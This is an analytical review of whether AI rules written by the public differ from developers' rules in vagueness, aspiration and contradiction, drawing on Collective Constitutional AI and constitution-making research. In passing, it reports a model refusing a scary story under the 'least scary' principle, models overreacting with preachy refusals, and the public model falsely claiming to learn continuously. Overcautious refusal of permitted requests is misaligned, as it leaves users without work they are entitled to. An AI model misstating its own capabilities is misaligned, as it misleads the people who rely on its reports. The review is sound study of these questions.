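It takes less work to ask a model or a person to rate how vague each rule is, but the ratings may reflect the rules' style. "Be decent to people who are grieving" sounds vague, but readers may agree about nearly every response it covers. Supporters of opposing parties may disagree about which claims are misinformation, even though "Do not repeat election misinformation" sounds specific.

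Dong and colleagues built a test around this contrast, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. They wrote ten policies that sounded vague but that their simulated raters should apply consistently, and ten that sounded concrete but should divide the raters. Their measure, which is based on how raters judge cases, ranked the ten consistent policies as the least ambiguous. A model that rated the policies' ambiguity directly ranked them in nearly the reverse order. Asking it to imagine how people with different views might disagree did not help. The researchers designed the examples to make direct ratings fail, so the result shows that this error can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

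The researchers checked the automated methods against human judgments. They wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a ban modelled on the American legal test for incitement to a statement that the university "affirms its commitment to truth". For each policy, 30 American adults, divided evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged 20 real campus controversies. Simulated raters ranked the policies somewhat as people did, with a moderate correlation of 0.48. Direct ratings by a model did much worse, and a score based on how concrete the individual words were was barely related to how much people disagreed. These results come from only one topic and 20 texts. Simulated raters may be good enough for choosing which rules to examine closely, but a claim about the public's drafting should rest on human judgments of at least a sample of the rules.

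The 20 policies also show why aspiration needs its own code. Statements of a university's values are aspirational, and Dong and colleagues placed them at the ambiguous end of the range. But a rule that names no act can score low on any measure of disagreement if every judge assumes that an ordinary response is consistent with the goal. It would then look precise even though it settled nothing. Coders can identify such a rule by checking whether they can name an act it requires or forbids, because that check does not depend on whether judges agree.

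Scoring the text alone can sometimes be useful. According to Dong and colleagues, Hall and Paschal used a model to score prediction-market contracts, which pay out based on the result of a future event, against a clarity checklist made specifically for those contracts. They found that the scores helped predict which contracts would later be disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the scores would identify the disputed one about 75% of the time. Nobody has shown that an equivalent checklist exists for AI rulebooks.

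### Counting contradictions

The formula from He and colleagues can be applied to a whole rulebook, but the judges in their experiments saw one rule at a time. Entropy measured this way cannot detect contradictions, because two precise rules can still conflict. To find contradictions, coders have to compare the rules with each other.

The number of pairs to check for contradictions grows faster than the number of rules. A list of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 75 rules form 2,775 pairs and 58 rules form 1,653. The longer list has 29% more rules but 68% more pairs. If 1% of the pairs in each list conflict, the longer list contains about 28 contradictions and the shorter one about 17. A researcher who compared only these totals might wrongly conclude that the longer list was drafted less carefully, even though the lists differ only in length.

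Dividing by the number of pairs corrects for this, as does repeatedly drawing 58 of the 75 rules at random and averaging the number of contradictions. But the rate per pair can also mislead. If the 75 rules cover three topics equally, only 900 of the 2,775 pairs are on the same topic. Adding a fourth topic would create many more pairs that are unlikely to conflict, so the rate would fall even if nobody had resolved a contradiction. Comparing the rate within each topic avoids this problem. General rules, such as one requiring helpfulness, need a separate count because they can conflict with almost any other rule.

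Coders also need to decide what counts as one rule. The list that He and colleagues adapted includes a rule that a response must be "helpful, honest, and harmless" and another that it must be "harmless, helpful, and honest". Anything that conflicts with one also conflicts with the other, so a raw count would include the same contradiction twice. Another rule combines privacy, independence, reputation, family, property and association. If a public process had produced a separate statement on each of these six subjects, its list would be longer but have the same content. Coders should therefore split combined rules into single demands and merge duplicates before they count.

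The right figure depends on the effect a study is meant to estimate. The rate better indicates how carefully people drafted the rules. But if a participatory process tends to produce longer lists, the additional contradictions result from choosing that process, and an estimate of its total effect should include them.

Two coders who each spent a minute on every pair of rules in the 75-rule list would need about 92 hours in total. A model could do a first pass, with people checking the pairs it flagged and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many contradictions it had missed.

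### The blind classifier test

The measures so far require someone to decide in advance which features to look for. The *blind classifier test* depends less on this choice. A reader or a trained model guesses which process produced a rulebook it has not seen before. If the process leaves recognizable patterns in the text, the guesses should be right more often than chance.

The researcher removes names, dates and other direct clues to origin from a collection of rulebooks written to the same brief. The researcher then trains a classifier on some of the rulebooks, each labelled with the process that produced it, and tests how well it predicts the process behind the others. The researcher needs to hold back whole rulebooks rather than individual rules, because rules from one document share vocabulary and sentence patterns. A classifier trained on half of a rulebook could recognise the other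 half from those similarities, without having learned any general difference between public and expert drafting.

The number of rulebooks also limits what the test can show. With ten unseen rulebooks, someone guessing by coin toss would get eight or more right about 5.5% of the time and nine or more about 1%. Testing thousands of individual rules from those ten documents would not change this much, because the process produced only ten texts. The test is impossible with one public rulebook and one developer's rulebook.

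Famous rulebooks make poor material even when there are enough of them. A language model may have been trained on Anthropic's constitution and recognise it. Format can also reveal which document is which. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of Anthropic's public texts, notes that the company wrote its 2026 constitution mainly for Claude and addresses the model directly. A classifier could separate that document from a list of public statements by checking for the word "you".

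The effect of the organisers' editing is harder to remove. The same analysis describes how participants in Collective Constitutional AI produced 1,127 statements, which the research team then moderated, grouped and reduced to a constitution. A classifier that identified this constitution as the public's might have detected the team's habits instead of the participants'. To separate the two, a researcher could have the same editors also prepare the experts' rules, or run the test on both the original statements and the edited list.

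If the classifier succeeds, the texts differ, but not necessarily in vagueness, aspiration or contradiction. It might be relying on the public writing more about fairness or using shorter words. A useful second test gives the classifier only the scores for the three traits. If it still beats chance on unseen rulebooks, the scores contain information about the process, and the researcher can check whether they differ in the predicted direction. If the classifier succeeds only with the full text, the processes produce texts that differ in some other way. Failure is less informative, because a small test can easily miss a modest difference.

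### Vagueness on purpose

Drafters may choose vague wording to reach a compromise or to leave room for cases they cannot foresee, so if one process produces vaguer rules than another, those rules are not necessarily worse.

A vote across opposing groups does not seem to favour vague rules, although it should if compromise were the main reason for vagueness. Dong and colleagues tested this in four discussions on Polis, the online platform that Huang and colleagues also used. One was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. In each, voters formed two opposing groups, and the researchers measured a statement's appeal by its support in the less favourable group. Vaguer statements did not attract more support in any of the four. In a British experiment where an AI system drafted statements for small groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous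 statements, while the number who disagreed hardly changed. Simulated raters supplied the ambiguity scores, and the researchers did not control for features such as length, so the evidence is tentative.

Flexibility is a stronger reason. Legal theory contrasts *rules*, in a narrower sense of the word, with *standards*. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule because it settles almost every case in advance, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because it leaves the decision to whoever applies it. The speed limit is easier to follow and enforce, but it permits driving at 50 km/h on ice. The standard can require a lower speed there, but it leads to more disputes.

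He and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate trade-off. They object that standards work well in law because institutions limit how people interpret them. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, courts follow earlier decisions, and higher courts correct lower ones. Constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards, so the same wording is riskier in an AI rulebook than in a statute. American courts also tolerate less vagueness when the stakes for individuals are high. They can strike down a criminal law that is too unclear for people to know what it forbids. A study of AI rules could similarly set a stricter standard for rules about weapons than for rules about tone.

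For each rule that leaves cases open, coders should record whether the document helps decide them, such as by giving reasons, factors to weigh or worked examples. A coder who scored Anthropic's 2026 constitution one sentence at a time would report vagueness that the surrounding explanations partly resolve. Coders should also take into account any reasons a citizens' assembly gives for its recommendations. If the organisers delete those reasons before training, the researcher should score the text both before and after the deletion, since the deletion may have created the vagueness.

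## Comparing AI rules written by the public and by developers

Collective Constitutional AI is probably still the most direct comparison of public and expert rule-writing, because Huang and colleagues published a rulebook from each process and trained a model on each. The in-house rulebook contains 58 principles that Anthropic was using for Claude in 2023. The public one contains 75 principles, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, derived from American adults' contributions. The researchers also described their process in enough detail to show which features of the public list came from the participants and which from the organisers.

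### From 1,127 statements to 275

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this condition had attracted more spam. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, choosing "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they did not discuss the statements with each other or see how a model would behave under them.

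The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, called "seeds", because participants in pilots without examples were often confused and proposed rules outside the project's scope. Seven of the seeds drew on Anthropic's list. The researchers thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, given that 275 statements remained after moderation. But at least nine of the 75 final principles closely follow a seed, and five of those nine seeds came from Anthropic's list. One of these five principles is to respect "the human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", in the same words as its seed. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* cites this principle as an example of a public rule that resembles an in-house one. Participants endorsed it, but it resembles the company's rule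 because the researchers adapted that rule and put it to a vote.

The seeds also gave participants a format to copy. All 21 were single sentences about what "the AI" should or shouldn't do, and none came with reasons or worked examples.

Moderators then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They kept 275, about a quarter of the total. They fixed the wording where they could, for example turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about users. The raw contributions were therefore probably less clear than the final list.

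Moderation removed some clear statements too. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything, and they rejected a statement about keeping up with current events for a similar reason. A rule that names an act can be rejected because the model is unable to do it. This doesn't apply to a rule about kindness, since a model can always be kinder. Moderation may therefore have made the list more aspirational than the participants' proposals. The researchers released the anonymised public input, so someone could check this by coding the rejected statements.

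### Which statements pass the consensus filter

Polis sorts voters with similar voting records into groups. In this experiment it found two, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked the 275 statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the estimated shares of each group that would agree:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the public list. If 90% of each group agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the statement passes. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67 and the statement fails, even though about 86% of all voters support it when the larger group is the one at 95%. A statement with 86% support in both groups has the same overall support, but it scores 0.74 and passes.

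The filter therefore favours statements that few people in either group reject. If the level of agreement is the same in both groups, it must be about 85% for a statement to pass. Even if everyone in one group agrees, 72% of the other group must agree too.

The filter doesn't necessarily favour vague statements. A rule against showing users how to harm themselves is fairly specific, and it got through. An unclear statement could even do worse than a clear one, because participants who don't understand it can choose "Pass / Unsure", which doesn't count as agreement. This would fit Dong and colleagues' finding that vaguer statements were no more popular in four other Polis discussions. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements drew the most "Pass / Unsure" votes, although their data would allow it.

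The filter is only part of the reason the final list may seem bland, because most of the statements were uncontroversial before the researchers applied it. The median consensus score was 0.70, just below the cut-off. For a typical statement, the gap between the shares of "Agree" and "Disagree" votes was about 75 percentage points.

The filter has a stronger effect on contradictions. If the same people vote on two statements and 85% agree with each, at least 70% must agree with both, which is unlikely if voters see the statements as opposites. In the experiment, one statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither passed. Huang and colleagues give these as examples of conflicting public statements, but the researchers had written both themselves as seed statements.

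Voters see one statement at a time, so they can approve principles that conflict only in particular cases. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI system should be as helpful as possible and that it should avoid harm, although the two often conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they added each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

### How editing changed the public's wording

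The researchers chose the cut-off to match Anthropic's list. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's principles, then took the public's statements in order of consensus until they also had 95. They expected training to work better if the two lists had a similar length and density of ideas.

Matching the public list to the length of Anthropic's hid one possible effect of public participation, because the public might otherwise have produced a longer or shorter list. It also made the public text depend on the expert text. If Anthropic's list had contained 50 ideas, the consensus threshold would have been higher and the public list shorter. To estimate the total effect of a public process, a researcher would need to let that process determine the length of the list.

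Next, three people merged similar statements and resolved their disagreements by consensus. This prevented popular ideas from appearing many times, but it sometimes made the wording broader. One participant wanted balanced information about "both sides of the political spectrum", another wanted all sides of "a question or political disagreement", and a third wanted all sides of a situation. The merged version covers "all sides of a situation" and doesn't mention politics. It can therefore conflict with the principle against expanding on conspiracy theories when a user asks whether the moon landing was faked. The narrower wording about the political spectrum would avoid this conflict.

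Finally, the researchers reworded each statement to begin "Choose the response that...", because Constitutional AI trains a model by comparing pairs of responses. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the response that is "most respectful". This turns a requirement into a comparison, so the rule no longer implies that some responses are too disrespectful to accept.

The rewording could also remove details. One merged statement required an AI system to "always identify itself as an AI immediately". A coder could check whether a system did that in its first message. The final principle omits "immediately" and favours the response that "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI. The editors' rewording made the principle less precise than what the public had proposed.

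The template also shifts the focus from the AI system to a single response. For example, the final list includes a preference for the response that is "least scary". A participant who wrote that AI should not be scary might have meant that it should not frighten people about its own intentions, but applying the principle to individual responses also counts against ghost stories.

### The two lists side by side

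Huang and colleagues labelled each principle in both lists with one or two words, such as "objectivity", and found that roughly half of the concepts overlapped. This compares topics, so it doesn't show whether the rules are equally precise. Some cases were also hard to decide. The researchers counted the public's rule about sexual harassment as overlapping with an in-house rule against insulting or harassing responses, but described the match as borderline.

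The researchers found that the public list gives more attention to objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encourage something desirable, while the in-house list focuses more on discouraging undesirable behaviour. Only 28 of the 75 public principles are worded in terms of the "least" or "less" of something. The researchers had aimed for an even mix of positive and negative seeds, so the seeds probably don't account for all of this difference.

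Both lists contain some very vague principles. The public's list includes preferences for the response with the "most good qualities" and for the one that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". He et al. cite "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" as too vague to offer clear guidance. But the in-house list also includes preferences for "more acceptable behavior" and, in another principle, for the response that is "more ethical and moral".

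The in-house list repeats itself more than the public list. Four consecutive principles concern offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds, and three others ask which response is less of a threat or risk to humanity. The word "harmless" appears six times. The list still has only 58 principles for its 95 ideas, compared with 75 principles in the public list, because Anthropic put several ideas into some of its principles. Constitutional AI draws principles at random, so an idea that appears in six of them affects training more often than an idea that appears in one, whether or not the drafters intended to give it more weight.

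The worst lines in each list don't show what the list is like overall, so the table uses every fifth principle, starting with the fifth, which gives 15 from the public list and 11 from the in-house list. It sorts them by whether they name a kind of content or act that a reader could point to in a response, or only a general quality.

| | Public sample (15) | In-house sample (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific content or act | Sexual harassment; threats or aggression; endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty; racist or sexist remarks | Other people's private information; implying that the AI has a body or can act in the world; giving specific legal advice |
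| Unclear | Invading privacy; being abusive or intrusive | Concern with its own benefits, such as self-preservation |
| General quality only | Fairness; respect and dignity; toxicity; human rights; the common good; acceptance of all kinds of people; equality; courtesy; human autonomy | Equality and fair treatment; offence to people with a non-Western education; being helpful, honest and harmless; friendliness; sounding like a peaceful and ethical person; existential risk; long-run risk to humanity |

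In both samples, 27% of the principles are specific (4 of 15 from the public and 3 of 11 from Anthropic). If the unclear ones count as specific, the shares are 40% for the public and 36% for Anthropic. This is a rough test because the coding was not blind, and a difference of 30 percentage points between the full lists could easily go undetected in samples this small. Still, the results don't support the idea that the public's rules were much vaguer than Anthropic's.

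Exceptions are a more promising sign of who wrote the rules. Anthropic's rules on medical, legal and financial advice each include a note in brackets that general questions about the subject are fine. Three other in-house principles set limits on harmlessness, for instance by discouraging responses that are "too preachy". None of the 75 public principles has a comparable limit, and some explicitly rule out exceptions, such as the one that requires good manners "in every scenario".

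Anthropic's staff had an advantage here because they had seen what models did with earlier rules. Bai and colleagues had already reworded principles to discourage overreaction after noticing it in training. The public had no such evidence, and a vote on single sentences gives people little reason to propose exceptions. One of the seed statements said that an AI system should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, such as medical or legal advice, but the final public list has no such rule. Participants might have supported a version that allowed general discussion, but the researchers did not offer them one.

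Exceptions matter for contradictions as well as for vagueness, because they can settle a conflict in advance. Both lists contain principles that can conflict, and neither list ranks them. In the public list, one principle favours the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", while another rules out responses that show users how to harm themselves. If a user asks for unfiltered instructions for self-harm, no response can follow both. In the in-house list, a novelist who wants a violent scene needs a response that is as helpful as possible, but Anthropic also wanted the response "most unobjectionable if shared with children".

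### How the two trained models differed

Huang and colleagues trained the two models with the same data, settings, number of steps and random seed, changing only the rulebook. They added no information about who wrote the rules, so the comparison tests the effect of these two texts without any effect of naming the authors. They ran the training only once for each text, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary between runs.

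The models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. To compare the models' helpfulness and harmlessness, human raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system also used in chess.

| Measure | Public model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
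| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The difference in harmlessness favoured the in-house model and was only just statistically significant. The paper's table labels the row "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the gap is small. The paper's abstract omits it, describing the models as equivalent on this measure, and Anthropic's December 2023 policy memo about the work of Huang and colleagues describes them as equally harmless.

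The public model was less biased than the in-house model in all nine categories of a social bias test, which asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and the researchers suggest that the public's principle on accessibility may explain this. On political opinions, the public model's answers matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often.

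None of these tests measures how closely either model followed its principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to measure this.

The closest evidence is a set of example conversations. The public model declined to write a very scary story about death, which fits the public's preference for the "least scary" response, while the in-house model wrote one. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the in-house model replied that it had no view. Two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models behaved this way.

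Some of the examples also suggest that the models don't always follow their principles. One public principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When someone asked the public model whether it could learn new things, its answer was that it was designed to learn continuously and became smarter with more data. The in-house model's answer, that its knowledge came from its initial training, was closer to the truth. The public model's answer fits the principle about learning but seems to break several others about accuracy.

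In another test, the researchers asked the public model whether it agreed with a principle against providing information without high confidence. The model agreed that accuracy was important but added that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is close to an argument against the principle. This was only partial agreement, and even full agreement in conversation would be weak evidence that the model follows the rule.

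### Other ways of asking the public

Later and parallel projects asked people for something other than short rules, and this affects what kind of text they could produce.

Members of the public can help write rules by reacting to specific cases. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes STELA, a project in which Bergman and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States to define rules for chatbots. According to *CALMA* (2025), the participants evaluated dialogues that the researchers had selected, along themes that the researchers had defined. A reaction to a particular dialogue gives a drafter something specific to work from. However, the organisers' choice of dialogues and themes largely determines which topics the rules cover, so a difference in coverage between these rules and developers' rules would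 reveal little about the participants.

OpenAI also used cases in its 2025 collective alignment project. Participants ranked candidate answers and wrote criteria for judging them, and a reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

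OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' views and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. In both versions, a model or a researcher worded the changes based on the public's judgements. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. How vague or precise the amendments are therefore reflects the drafters and their tools at least as much as the public.

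The 80% figure is also a poor guide to how well the public's views match the Spec's text. OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified" and notes that the ranking depends on which model interprets the Spec. A participant who seems to disagree with the Spec may disagree only with that model's interpretation.

A different approach is to ask the public for goals. For *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya and colleagues held two online dialogues with representative samples of Americans about how chatbots should handle mental health. Participants first learned about the subject and saw examples of chatbot behaviour. They then submitted more than 1,000 statements proposing outcomes to aim for, outcomes to avoid and values that should limit how a chatbot pursues these goals. The researchers predicted how each person would have voted on statements that person had not seen, and compared support across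 groups defined by age, religion, party, income and other traits.

The result was a set of "normative objectives", and experts were left to work out which rules would achieve them. The objectives are aspirational because Konya and colleagues asked for aspirations. Coding them as public rules and comparing them with a company's detailed policies would show a large difference, but it would come from how the work was divided between the public and experts.

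A recent Google DeepMind study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), appears at first to support the link between participation and vagueness. The researchers built AI agents that represent individual people in a discussion. In one experiment, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for groups of AI agents that work together, and another agent redrafted the text after each round. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. The researchers then switched to a task in which the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which produced more varied outcomes and a greater risk of dissatisfaction.

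Agents agreed easily on open-ended text mainly because a list of rules can grow, whereas giving one priority a larger share of a budget leaves less for the others. Each policy could contain three to ten rules, so the drafting agent could usually include what everyone wanted. In 90% of cases, the simulated person found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy. The agents did not agree mainly because the text committed them to very little, since many of the rules were concrete. In 916 of the 1,000 policies, at least one rule required a human to approve certain actions, and 35 policies protected agents that reported problems.

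If real groups behave the same way, open-ended participation would tend to produce longer lists and more potential conflicts, but not necessarily vaguer rules. The evidence for this is weak. Language models may agree more readily than people do, and the researchers encouraged more concrete rules in half of the discussions by listing the tools available to the agents. Anthis and colleagues also ran an experiment with 746 people, but those participants only divided budgets, so no group of people wrote rules together in either experiment.

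### Authorship, aggregation or format

Developers' current rulebooks make the comparison harder. Anthropic's current constitution explains its reasons at length, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mix of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from use. The Spec also ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals that affected the higher levels. The public therefore has a better chance of changing an ordinary default than a top-level rule.

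The 2023 public list differs greatly from both of these documents in length, explanation and the handling of conflicts. But Anthropic's own 2023 list differs from its 2026 constitution in most of the same ways, although staff drafted both. Changes in how the company trains its models explain the differences better than changes in who writes the rules.

Engineering also limited the size of an earlier set of expert rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) drew on advice from domain and legal experts but used only a small set of rules. The researchers expected to need further work on model design before they could handle hundreds or thousands. A short rulebook may therefore reflect what a training method could handle at the time.

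The format of the two 2023 lists probably explains most of the vagueness they share, because the template turned both the public's and Anthropic's requirements into preferences for more or less of some quality. Aggregation (moderation, voting and merging) explains why the public list has no openly opposed principles and contains the same number of ideas as Anthropic's. It also explains some of the public list's breadth, as in the merged principle about presenting all sides.

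Authorship best explains the difference in subject matter. In three statements, participants asked for accessibility or understanding for people with disabilities, while none of the seed statements mentioned disability. Participants also wrote ten statements about objectivity or bias that were similar enough for the researchers to merge, while one seed statement was about political balance. These differences between what the public proposed and what Anthropic had written are real, but they are not evidence that the public writes more vaguely.

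The public's rules may lack exceptions because of who wrote them or because of the format they were written in. Anthropic could separate the two by asking its own staff to write rules through Polis, with the same seeds, votes and template. If the staff's rules also lacked exceptions, the format would be responsible. If the staff still wrote exceptions, Anthropic could then show members of the public the same examples of overcautious models that the staff had seen, and check whether the public wrote exceptions too.

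## Checking the pattern against constitutions, regulations and citizens' assemblies

Countries have written hundreds of constitutions since 1789, some in private and some after mass consultations, and political scientists have recorded what many of them contain. If public participation reliably changes the text of rules, these constitutions should show some sign of it.

In studies of constitution-making, "participation" can mean electing the drafters, sending in proposals, commenting on a draft or voting on the finished text in a referendum. Only proposals and comments let people supply content directly, as participants did in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. A referendum can still affect the text, because drafters who expect one may leave out anything that might lead voters to reject it.

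### How much public input reaches the text

Hudson, in *The Veil of Participation*, studied three well-known cases of constitution drafting, in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland. He compared public submissions with committee minutes and successive drafts, and carried out 67 interviews. He concluded that a constitution is highly unlikely to include what a citizen proposes, even when leading politicians ask for proposals and professional staff pass them on to the drafters. South Africa's campaign for public participation included a full-page advertisement of Nelson Mandela phoning in his own submission. More than 1.5 million South Africans took part in some way, but their participation had a negligible effect on the text.

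Public participation was relatively successful in Iceland. After the banking crisis, voters chose a council of 25 people from 522 candidates to write a new constitution. According to *Can “We the People” really help draft a national constitution?*, an interview with Hudson in Policy & Internet, 204 people posted written proposals on the council's website, and almost 10% of the proposals changed the draft. Proposals about rights were the most likely to change it.

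Hudson explains the variation by the strength of political parties. Strong parties are less likely to include the public's ideas than weak ones, which are more exposed to public pressure. Iceland's council worked without parties, so its members relied more on what the public sent them. Hudson also tested the theory on 16 shorter case studies and with statistics across countries. If he is right, how much a consultation changes a text could depend on who makes the final decision. OpenAI kept that decision for itself in its 2025 exercise, whereas Huang and colleagues trained a model on the list produced by the public's votes.

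Evidence from Tunisia seems to contradict this pessimism. The country's constituent assembly collected more than 2,500 proposals from citizens between December 2012 and February 2013. Maboudi (2020), in *Reconstituting Tunisia*, compared them with three drafts of the constitution and found that the final draft included 43% of the proposals. More popular proposals were more likely to become provisions, as were those about rights and freedoms.

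The 43% and the 10% measure different things. The Icelandic figure counts proposals that generated a change in the draft, while the Tunisian figure counts proposals whose content appears in the final text. Someone who proposes freedom of expression will find it in almost any modern constitution, whether or not the drafters read the proposal. Suppose 43 of 100 proposals appear in a final draft, and 30 of those were already in the draft before the consultation. At most 13 could have added something new. The link with popularity has the same weakness, because elected drafters often want what their voters want. In *Author Interview*, Hudson describes connecting the content of submissions with the content of a constitution as a significant methodological challenge.

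A low adoption rate matters for the argument about fingerprints. If drafters discard nine proposals in ten, and perhaps rewrite the tenth, the final text may look the same even if the public writes much more vaguely than experts. A researcher who finds no difference between finished texts would learn little about how the public writes, but might learn what a policymaker would get by paying for that kind of process.

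Drafters can also overrule a clear public preference. Most Kenyans opposed Islamic courts, but the 2010 constitution included them to satisfy the Muslim minority (Sethi 2023, *Reassessing Public Participation in Constitution-Making Processes*).

### Which provisions differ

Content does differ in broader comparisons across countries. Among 195 constitutions that 118 countries adopted from 1974 onwards, those made with more public participation contained more democratic provisions. Coders scored participation in each process from 0 to 6, summed across the stages of choosing the drafters, writing the text and approving it. They separately scored *inclusion*, meaning whether all the major parties, interest groups and ethnic or religious communities had a place in the process. Inclusion did not predict the number of democratic provisions.

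Participation was most clearly associated with additional provisions when the public helped choose the drafters at the beginning or approve the text at the end. Members of the public do not write anything at either stage. These results are correlations, so they do not show that participation caused the additional provisions.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount, in *The Citizen as Founder*, looked only at referendums. In their sample of 413 constitutions, voters had approved 95, either alone or together with another body. They counted how many of six kinds of public office, from head of state to municipal officials, were elective. The average was 2.26 for constitutions that went to a referendum and 1.8 for the rest. Of the constitutions that voters approved, 87% also provided for referendums in ordinary government, compared with 45% of the whole sample. But the share that let citizens propose laws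 themselves, about one in six, was much the same as among constitutions that assemblies or legislatures had approved.

The same article describes a case in which a referendum led to a change in the text. In 1992 the ruling party of the Seychelles dominated the commission that drafted a new constitution. The draft allocated more than a third of legislative seats according to the presidential vote, which critics saw as a way to guarantee the president a majority. More than 40% of voters rejected the draft, enough to defeat it. The commission started again, this time with the main opposition party, live television coverage and proposals from interest groups. Its second draft no longer tied those seats to the presidential vote, and more than 70% of voters approved it in 1993.

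The two drafts came from the same country less than a year apart, so history and legal tradition cannot explain the difference. But the opposition's return, the publicity and the interest groups' proposals all came at the same time, and any of them could have changed the formula. The revision replaced one arithmetical formula with another and left the rule about as precise as before, so a process can change what a rule requires without making it vaguer.

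That also limits what the larger studies can contribute. They record whether a constitution has a provision on a subject, but not how detailed it is, so a single vague sentence on referendums counts the same as a page of exact procedure.

### Vaguer or more detailed?

Elkins and colleagues describe two predictions about wording, both drawing on work by the economist Stefan Voigt. One is that participation makes a constitution less coherent. More participants bring more conflicting interests, so drafters trade concessions and borrow clauses from different places, and the results may not fit together. This resembles the claim that public processes produce contradictory AI rules.

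The other prediction is that participation makes a constitution *more* specific. People who distrust each other want to write down exactly what they have agreed, as they would in a contract. They may also see a new constitution as a rare opportunity to include matters that a legislature would normally handle, and insist on doing so. Thailand's 1997 constitution, for example, set up many watchdog bodies and described them in detail. Brazilians sent 61,000 proposals to the body drafting their 1988 constitution, which came to almost 60,000 words and is among the longest in the world.

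Elkins and colleagues tested neither prediction. Brazil's constitution is weaker evidence for the second than it seems, because Hudson found that proposals from the public had little effect on the text. Most of its length probably has other causes.

*Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement* (Ginsburg, 2010) gives the fullest account of when drafters choose detail. It separates *scope*, the range of topics a constitution covers, from *detail*, how much it settles about each one. Both take time to negotiate, so drafters in a hurry have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

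According to Ginsburg, the best amount of detail depends partly on the readers. A small group with a common background can leave a lot unsaid. "Thou shalt not kill" works as a rule because most people already know the exceptions for self-defence and war. A large and varied population needs more of this in writing, but will also find it harder to agree on what to write. Participation could therefore make detail both more necessary and harder to agree on, and theory alone cannot predict whether the resulting rules will be more or less detailed. By the same reasoning, another possible explanation for the lack of exceptions in the public's 2023 AI principles is that participants thought them too obvious to mention.

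Uncertainty also affects how specific the wording is. A party that expects to lose power wants precise limits on whoever replaces it. Drafters who worry about new technology or other outside changes prefer general wording that they can adapt later. Ginsburg expects the fear of losing power to matter more in most constitutional negotiations. The balance may be different for AI rules because AI systems change so quickly.

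He then analyzed about 325 constitutions statistically. He measured scope as the share of 49 topics a constitution covers, and detail as the share of follow-up questions it answers about those topics. For instance, a constitution that creates a human rights commission scores higher on detail if it states how many commissioners there are and how long they serve. Each estimate below holds the other factors in the analysis constant.

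| Factor | Words | Scope | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more point on a democracy index | +676 | +0.4 percentage points | +0.3 percentage points |
| Former British colony | +13,316 | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Former Spanish colony | +4,339 | +5 percentage points | +5 percentage points |

More democratic countries had longer constitutions that covered more topics in greater detail. This is the opposite of what one might expect if public involvement in politics generally made texts vaguer. But the analysis did not measure participation in the drafting. Because a democracy can write a constitution in secret and a dictatorship can hold a national consultation, the result is only indirect evidence about whether participation leaves recognizable marks on a text.

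The figures for former colonies suggest that length is an unreliable measure of a constitution's precision. Constitutions in former British colonies were much longer than others but settled slightly fewer questions, which Ginsburg links to the British style of drafting. A difference attributed to public participation could just as easily come from the drafters' legal training.

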